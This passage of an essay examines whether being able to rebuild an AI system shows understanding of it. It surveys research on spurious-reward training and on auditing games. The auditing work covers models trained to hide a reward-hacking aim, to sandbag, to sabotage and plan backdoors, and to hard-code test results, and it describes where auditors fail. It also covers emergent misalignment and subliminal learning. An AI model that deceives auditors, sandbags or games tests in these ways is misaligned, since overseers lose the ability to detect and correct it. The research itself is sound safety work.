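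Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image-recognition network with batch normalisation but added random noise after each rescaling. The noise followed a different pattern at every step, so each layer's inputs kept changing. If the benefit came from stable inputs, the noise should have removed it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without batch normalisation, whose inputs were more stable. When the researchers added the same noise to that network, it could not train at all.

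Because the mean and spread of the inputs may be the wrong way to measure the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a measure based on the gradient, which the training software uses to change a layer's weights. They compared each layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers had changed. Networks with batch normalisation had about as much shift as plain ones by this measure too, and sometimes more.

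Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then remains a good guide for some distance, so the software can safely take larger steps. Other ways of rescaling helped about as much, although they made the inputs less stable than in a plain network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also states that the original motivation "seems not to be a valid explanation". Researchers agree less about what should replace it. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), for instance, credits the way the method separates the length of a set of weights from its direction.

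Between 2015 and 2018, an engineer who believed in internal covariate shift would have passed a rebuild test on batch normalisation, because it takes only a few lines of code. She would have got some of Woodward's what-if questions wrong, such as what happens if someone adds noise after the rescaling. She could have answered others, because Ioffe and Szegedy had already pointed out that the method makes a network less sensitive to settings such as the size of each training step. That knowledge was probably enough for everyday work. Like the Hadza bow makers, engineers who used the familiar design had little reason to discover their mistake.

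### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. Part of its training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program sets the reward signal r to 1 if an answer matches the correct one and to 0 otherwise. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group, the model's other attempts at the same problem:

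A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

DeepSeek did not release all the details of how it trained R1. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications that followed, other groups reached comparable performance with similar procedures and open data. These were fairly strict rebuilds, because the groups had to work out missing details and assemble their own data. Their success might seem good evidence that the field had design understanding of the recipe. The recipe also had an obvious explanation, since the model learned from a signal that marked which answers were right.

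In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by removing the information from the signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with each of five reward rules and kept everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Reward rule | Answers that score 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
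|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a wrong answer the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | About half, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for a final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The model made similar gains whether each answer had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, though at different speeds.

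The usual theory of faulty rewards does not predict this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of training with unreliable checking programs. Let a be the chance that the program accepts a wrong answer, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, they multiply the useful signal by

J = 1 − a − b

As long as J is above zero, the model should still improve, only more slowly. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A coin toss accepts half the right answers and half the wrong ones, so J is zero and the model should drift without improving.

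Suppose a rebuild test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and required a gain of 20 points on MATH-500. If a bug made one team's checking program return random scores, the team could still pass without noticing the bug. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including a run with spurious rewards as a control. Judges who did so would learn that a 20-point gain on this model is weak evidence that the reward works.

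### Which models improved

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models, including some from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family. The random and incorrect rewards that had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually had no effect on models outside the Qwen family or made them worse.

The researchers suspected that the difference came from habits the models had before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short Python program in the middle of an answer and then predicts the program's output, since it cannot run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers where it wrote code, and in 28.0% of the others. To test whether the habit itself mattered, the researchers made each model begin its answer with a sentence proposing to use Python.

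| Model | Effect of random and incorrect rewards | Answers with code before training | MATH-500 score before training | Score when made to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Large gains from both | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clear gain from incorrect rewards, less from random ones | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | Little change | None | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Little gain, or a loss | None | 36.8% | 15.2% |

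Making the models write code in their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training, but it lowered the other three models' scores. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to 95.6%. The training seems to have strengthened something this model already did often and that happened to work well for it.

Code is probably only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

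### Why random rewards might help

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping stops the pushes towards and away from any answer from cancelling out, as they otherwise should when rewards are random. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show how clipping can favour likely tokens when rewards are random. On average, it pushes a token's probability up if it has fallen below a lower limit, and down if it has risen above an upper limit. For a token that starts with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never gets the downward push, but it can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68 and get the upward one. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross both limits, so it has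 no such advantage. Over many rounds, what the model was already likely to write becomes more likely.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but by February 2026 they were presenting clipping as the explanation.

Wu and colleagues think the main cause is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the problems in a newer set.

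They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. The obvious explanation of the recipe therefore still holds in some cases, since a model may need correct rewards to improve on unfamiliar problems.

Some of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of training, including the one by Shao and colleagues. In most of them, the score before training was well below the official or standard figure for the same model. Better prompts and settings could have closed much of the gap without any training. Wu and colleagues similarly found that Qwen's base models did much worse when they received questions in the official chat layout, so part of the apparent improvement came from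 the model adapting to the layout.

Other experiments contradict the clipping explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and found that its score often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which they consider too few to teach the model anything useful. Random rewards also improved a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model. That Llama showed signs of contamination on MATH-500 too, so its improvement does not rule out contamination as the cause. But a small Qwen model that may also have been contaminated did not make similar gains, which suggests that contamination is not enough by itself.

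Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of a group's G answers are right, random rewards destroy, on average,

n(G − n) / G

of the signal in favour of the right answers. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are right and about 0.9 when 15 are. However, the same formula gives the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so on average nothing is left. This may help to explain why strong models escape harm, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

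Chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained with GRPO on random rewards and saw performance rise in one run and fall in another, though only the random starting conditions differed. Two other algorithms, which do not use clipping, did not change performance, as theory predicts. When runs vary this much, a researcher who does only a few could find support for almost any explanation.

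Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used more runs and controlled the comparison more tightly. They took two snapshots of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more selective data. Both snapshots learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later snapshot gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a different set of shared answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The difference must therefore have come from the models rather than the answers or rewards.

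In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. One run still raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. They conclude that the model had abilities it was not fully using, and that the instruction helped training bring them out. They also found gains on newly generated problems, so they reject contamination as a complete explanation. Their account explains more about when random rewards help than about what changes inside the model.

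Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the model's internals and traced the gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to retrieving memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi still treat the question as open. The explanations are partly compatible, since clipping could strengthen a memorised answer just as it strengthens a habit of writing code. But after more than a year, these researchers still disagree about why the recipe works. A rebuild test could not have settled the disagreement, because they can all run the recipe and would all have passed.

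### Rebuilding from an explanation

A different kind of rebuild does test an explanation. The builder starts with a claim about how part of a trained network works and uses only that claim to build a replacement for that part. If the claim is wrong or leaves out something important, the replacement should behave differently from the original.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A neuron is a single unit of a network that produces a number, and each neuron in this group produces a high number when it detects a curve at a particular angle. They studied the weights leading to these neurons and worked out how earlier layers detect lines and edges and how later layers combine them into curves.

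One of them then wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights of a blank network according to this account, setting up hundreds of neurons across five layers. He chose the weights without looking at the original ones or training the network, so if the account had been badly wrong, nothing else in the procedure would have made the new neurons detect curves.

The team tested both networks on artificial images of curves with different angles and degrees of bend. The handmade neurons responded roughly like the originals, but they handled changes in colour and texture less well. The account therefore captured how the network recognises a plain curve but left out some of what makes it work on ordinary photographs.

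Comparing activations on chosen images is a fairly gentle test. A harder one is to put the handmade part into the original network and see how much of its performance comes back. The share recovered is

(score with the replacement − score with the part removed) / (original score − score with the part removed)

Suppose a network scores 70%, falls to 50% when someone removes a part, and rises to 62% with a handmade replacement. The replacement recovers 12 of the 20 lost points, or 60%. The other 40% roughly measures what the explanation leaves out, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, which makes the part look less important than it is.

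Researchers can also test claims about language models by replacing activations, although this does not rebuild a mechanism. Yan and colleagues copied activations from the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time. If the original then answered correctly, that layer must have carried information that mattered to the answer. Accuracy recovered well up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The same procedure recovered almost no accuracy in a Llama model.

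Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also strengthened or weakened particular neurons, which raised or lowered the model's scores on contaminated problems. This is good evidence about where the retrieval happens. But they transplanted activations from a trained network, much as NASA's engineers restored an old F-1 component instead of making a new one, so nobody had to know how to write the mechanism by hand. The explanation also leaves out the model's small gains on problems it had not memorised, which they think may come from learning the expected layout.

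Rerunning a training recipe tests whether people know the recipe, which Lillicrap and Kording consider the most useful thing to understand about a network. This has worked for entire reasoning models. Rebuilding a mechanism by hand tests whether people know what the training produced. The curve detectors rebuilt this way are a few hundred neurons that recognise one kind of shape in an old image network, while the most advanced language models have many billions of weights. Nobody can yet explain such a model well enough to write even a large part of it by hand.

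A company could still try the method on one habit. Suppose the five engineers believed that their assistant gives in to customers because a few of its neurons respond to insistence and make agreement more likely. They could replace those neurons with ones they wrote themselves and ask the assistant the same questions as before. If it gave in to the same customers and corrected the same ones, they would have real evidence of behavioural understanding, though only of that habit. They would also have to know about the habit before starting.

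## Experiments in finding hidden misbehaviour in models

The third objection to the rebuild test is that people who can build a model may be poor at noticing its misbehaviour. Researchers have studied this by planting an unwanted behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it.

### An auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a contest they called an auditing game. They gave a version of Claude the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, even with answers people would not want. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for including chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged.

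*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. First, the researchers trained the model on invented documents that described biases in reward models. Next, they used examples and rewards to teach it to exploit most of these biases. They left out a few to test whether the model would also exploit biases it had only read about, which would suggest that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it confess. Concealment fitted the aim, because one of the invented biases was that reward models gave very low scores to answers admitting to flaws from training.

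Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. Three received its weights and a sample of its training data, and all found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described such audits as taking a team a few days.

One useful clue came from making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to keep the secret when writing as the assistant but not when imitating a user, and Marks said the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". However, only 1.2% of these messages revealed anything about the biases, so an auditor would need 58 of them for an even chance of seeing one that did. Other clues came from sparse autoencoders, tools that separate the activity inside a model into patterns that people may be able to interpret. Some patterns became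 active when the model was considering its aim, even if the question was innocent.

The training data probably mattered too. Anthropic later set AI agents the same task, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were the most important to their success. This favours the rebuild test, because a team that assembles the data for a rebuild can search it.

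The team would still need a reason to search the data. The auditors were looking for a hidden aim, whereas the five engineers would be trying to match the old assistant's scores. They might run a million examples through a script without reading any. The data in the game were also unusually revealing because they included documents that described the biases outright.

### A rebuild of the audited model

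Sheshadri and colleagues did something close to a rebuild, although they used AI freely. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on the same documents and replaced the reinforcement learning in the second stage with a simpler method. The rebuild worked in the sense that the copy exploited the biases, including five that they had left out of the second stage, and almost never confessed when questioned.

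But two methods that had exposed the original, writing the user's message and asking the model to complete a third-person passage about "the assistant", almost never worked on the copy. The second method had revealed something in 11.4% of attempts on the original. Sheshadri and colleagues think their last stage of training taught the copy to keep its secret more generally. Two models with the same aim therefore differed in how much an auditor could learn from them. If a company rebuilt its assistant in order to inspect the copy, finding no misbehaviour in the copy would not rule it out in the original.

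The rebuilders found a clue inside the copy, a pattern of activity that appeared when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But they already knew which biases to look for. In the original Llama model, the same pattern responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry terms. The rebuilders were unsure whether finding it would have led an auditor to the hidden aim.

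### How often auditors succeed

Anthropic's AI agents found the aim of the original model in 13% of attempts when working alone. They tended to stick to an early guess. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later ran a broader test, *AuditBench*. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by training each of 14 behaviours into it in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

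| Tool the AI auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three, without the second AI model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
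| Records of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The second AI model helped because it tried a wide variety of prompts. Without it, auditors who were able to make the audited model continue plain text never did so in two-thirds of their runs. Success also depended on how the audited model had learned its behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, most tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

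One of the 14 behaviours was deferring to users who are wrong, which the engineers' assistant might also do. The auditor found it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with records of earlier conversations. But the records also distracted the auditor from other behaviours. It found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without the records and in 37 with them.

Finding evidence was often easier than working out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder gave the auditors a good clue by pointing to the format of programming-contest problems, but they followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A rebuild test doesn't involve this kind of guesswork, because the organisers tell the team what result to aim for.

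Access to a model's internal activity may not help much in predicting its behaviour either. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. AI agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that read only the conversation.

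Human auditors have had mixed results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid this evidence, and the researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. This was one game with one experienced auditor, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

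Auditors did much worse against opponents who were trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute asked a human team which of five models were concealing their abilities. In the first round, the team classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that were not concealing anything. With more access, it classified two correctly.

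AI auditors raise false alarms too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read conversations in which an ordinary Llama model answered direct questions about itself. The auditor correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk in only 8% of trials. Even if it flagged every model that did have a quirk, the likelihood ratio would be 100/92, or about 1.09, so an alarm alone would be almost no evidence of a quirk. When the model was given other instructions, the auditor was correct in about half of trials. Most of the false alarms were vague, typically describing a wish to keep users engaged, so a specific accusation probably deserves more attention.

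Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own, as in the incidents OpenAI has reported.

### Whether good builders make good auditors

These experiments show that auditing draws on knowledge and habits that a rebuild test doesn't require. But none of them measured how well the auditors could rebuild a model, so they don't show that the two abilities are unrelated. People who are good at one may well tend to be good at the other.

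Rebuilding and auditing a model require some of the same skills, because certain audits require the auditor to train the model. The second round of the UK game allowed training, and the human team did slightly better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method in which the auditor trains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, the method exposed hidden behaviour even when the auditor didn't know what triggered it, though nobody has yet compared it properly with other methods. An engineer who had never run a training job would struggle to use it.

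The people in these games would also be a poor sample for measuring the connection, because they were mostly AI researchers and probably nearly all of them could have built a small training pipeline. We can learn little about how non-builders would do from an experiment in which everyone can build. In the first Anthropic game, the obvious difference between the team that failed and the three that succeeded was in their access to the model and its training data, not in their skill at building.

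Results from AI auditors may not apply to people. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes fail in ways that a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation.

### Emergent misalignment

Auditors can miss a habit because somebody has hidden it, but builders can also create one without meaning to. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws. In 2025, they reported that it also began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's group discovered it by accident.

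This comes closest to a direct example of the third objection, because the people who trained the model did not expect what it would do. However, they noticed it afterwards, so the example is better evidence that builders can fail to foresee misalignment than that they cannot detect it.

Many groups have since recreated the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on medical, financial and sports data, then asked each model 168 questions on other subjects, eight times each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced the effect by training models to stop refusing requests in one narrow area, without using insecure code.

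Training data does not have to be harmful to make a model misaligned. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on unusual tastes. In a similar dataset that Li and colleagues used, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The paper reports that 5.9% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on odd aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another group had measured 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

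Differences between these rates don't mean much. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a rate depends on which model judges the answers, where the researchers set the threshold and which questions they ask. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in quite different ways.

Explaining the effect has been harder than reproducing it. Some researchers found internal activity they associate with a "misaligned persona", and they think bad examples teach the model to play a villain. Others found that training on different bad data changed models internally in nearly the same direction, which suggested a general direction for misalignment.

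Li and colleagues dispute both explanations. They argue that the misbehaviour spreads from the training data to questions that the original model represents in a similar way. For each test question, they recorded the activity inside the model before fine-tuning as a list of numbers, a, and compared it with the average for the training questions, c:

distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so similar questions have a small distance. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the training data tended to get the most evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 would mean that more distant questions always got less evil answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activity inside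 a model before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues then changed the form of the training data but not its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. The misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. The supposedly general direction also did not carry over between every pair of datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

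If Li and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment can be predicted, and the objection is about what people know today. Their measure ranks the questions on which a model will behave worst, but an engineer must first suspect that the data will cause trouble. A team could also reproduce the effect perfectly without being able to answer a what-if question such as "What if we rewrote the examples as code?"

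Reading the training data is often not enough to raise suspicion of hidden misbehaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. They tested whether AI systems could predict these results from a description of the model and a sample of the data.

Seventeen leading models forecast the risk that misbehaviour would increase. They rated a case in which it did increase as riskier than one in which it did not between 48% and 65% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the worst of them did no better than guessing. A system that Chen and colleagues trained on the results from weaker models achieved 80%. Its most useful input was an AI model's rating of how strongly the data pushed towards any kind of misbehaviour, not just the kind being forecast.

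The experiment measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and did not test human forecasters, who might do better or worse. But a team that assembles data for a rebuild faces much the same problem. The 80% result suggests that reading the data closely can help if the reader also has records of how similar data affected other models.

### Subliminal learning

Sometimes a close reading of the training data would probably reveal nothing unusual. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats. They then ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the results. The data never mention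 cats, but the student sometimes acquires the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, one student replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

Treutlein and colleagues may have seen a more worrying case. To make training data for their saboteurs, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts. They later prompted one of the saboteurs with "The next time I'm deployed", and it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. They call this a possible example of subliminal learning, but some of the transcripts contained open sabotage, so the saboteur could have learned its aim from those. The human auditor had not tried this prompt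 during the game.

Subliminal learning weakens the one clear advantage that rebuilders had in the auditing game. Suppose the company used an older assistant that gave in too easily to customers to write some of its training data. The engineers might read thousands of product descriptions by the older assistant, find nothing wrong, retrain on them and pass the habit to the new assistant. The rebuild would succeed, but the engineers would not have recognised that the descriptions caused the problem.

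The trait may not always pass, though. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, whether the trait passes could depend on a setting that the engineers chose only to save memory.

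## Records from AI developers: what AI changes, and incidents they did not foresee

Whether a rebuild test covers the right parts of a stack depends on which parts AI changes and how closely people read the results. AI developers have published some figures on both, and have described faults in models that their own staff trained. These descriptions give some idea of how people who can build a model cope when it behaves in ways they did not intend.

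### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that the share for September 2026 was over 90%, citing Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing.

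According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the second quarter, Anthropic had put the figure for the typical engineer at eight times. The two figures may measure slightly different things, since a few people running many agents could raise an average without affecting the typical engineer. Anthropic also warns that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

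The share of code that AI writes depends on what counts as code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The group estimated that AI was then writing about 50% of merged lines across the company, although a minority of teams were well above that. With single-use scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90%.

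Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an attempt to measure AI's part in all of the company's research and development, not just coding. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least "collaborated" on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

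Bodkin and colleagues explain that an AI leads a task if it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. They point out that the person can do all three without understanding the result.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model judged how automated each kind was, so the 26% is an AI model's estimate.

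### What AI changes

Some of this work is on the software that trains models. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster version must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

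A rebuild test could easily miss changes of this kind. Suppose an AI agent had sped up the five engineers' pipeline by rewriting its kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on the chips. The engineers could rebuild the pipeline with plain, slow arithmetic and get an assistant with nearly the same scores. If the judges looked only at the scores, the engineers would pass without knowing anything about the kernels the company runs. They would have shown they know what the kernels are supposed to compute, which would help them check the fast version. But they might not know that the fast version contains a shortcut that fails on very long questions.

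AI also repairs the infrastructure used for training. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The engineer almost certainly learned less from supervising the fixes than that person would have learned from making them.

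Automated research also happens outside the big companies. The researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a project in which AI agents run experiments on training a small language model using a single graphics chip. Bodkin and colleagues cite it as an example of a fully automated research loop in which nobody reviews the intermediate results. Such a loop could improve a training recipe much as the students in Lille improved their wheel, by finding a better setting without finding out why it is better.

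If AI can work on all these things, a large company may have few parts that AI never changes. But the objection to the rebuild test requires only that some parts change much more than others and that the test may cover the wrong ones. Redwood Research's finding that a minority of teams were far ahead of the rest gives this some support, although Anthropic's overall percentages do not show how the changes are spread across its stack.

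### Who still reads the code

People can stop writing code and still understand it, as long as they read what AI writes. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 sets of changes the day before and 27 the day before that, all written by Claude. If he had spent a ten-hour day only reading those 27 sets, he would have had about 22 minutes for each.

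Some researchers have said that they no longer read much code either. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He added that researchers and engineers in all parts of the stack increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that the only real choice was to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. It is unclear from either statement how much of this code goes into the systems that train and run models, where reading it matters more than it does for a script that somebody will use once.

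Companies now use AI to review some of their code and the records of what their AI agents have done. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they can merge. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. This result supports automated review, and it also shows that the engineers had missed those bugs. A different system reviews what Anthropic's AI agents have done. IT之家 reports that it flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most urgent go to a person.

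Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating AI R&D could weaken oversight, because researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors. But they also think automation could help, by freeing researchers to spend more time on oversight and because AI agents leave much fuller records of their work than people do.

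They compare AI to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write complicated software without writing machine instructions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks engineers must read every line, because hardly any programmers read what their compiler produces, yet many understand their programs well. The comparison fails when a request leaves something open. A compiler translates exact instructions by fixed rules, but an AI agent asked to "make this faster" has to decide what it may sacrifice. The person who asked won't know what it decided without reading the code, testing it or asking the agent.

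### Comments on open-source code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations. Of these, 1,278 belonged to 179 prominent AI developers, and the other 857 were AI projects at 45 larger organisations. The researchers compared the first three months of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with the nine months to June 2026.

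They examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can review before they are merged. They classed a pull request as AI-assisted if it contained a trace of a coding agent, such as a note naming Claude as co-author. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

The main measure was how many comments human reviewers attached to particular lines of code. In early 2024, they left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.82 (46% of the earlier rate) in pull requests that showed no sign of AI and to 1.44 (36%) in those that did.

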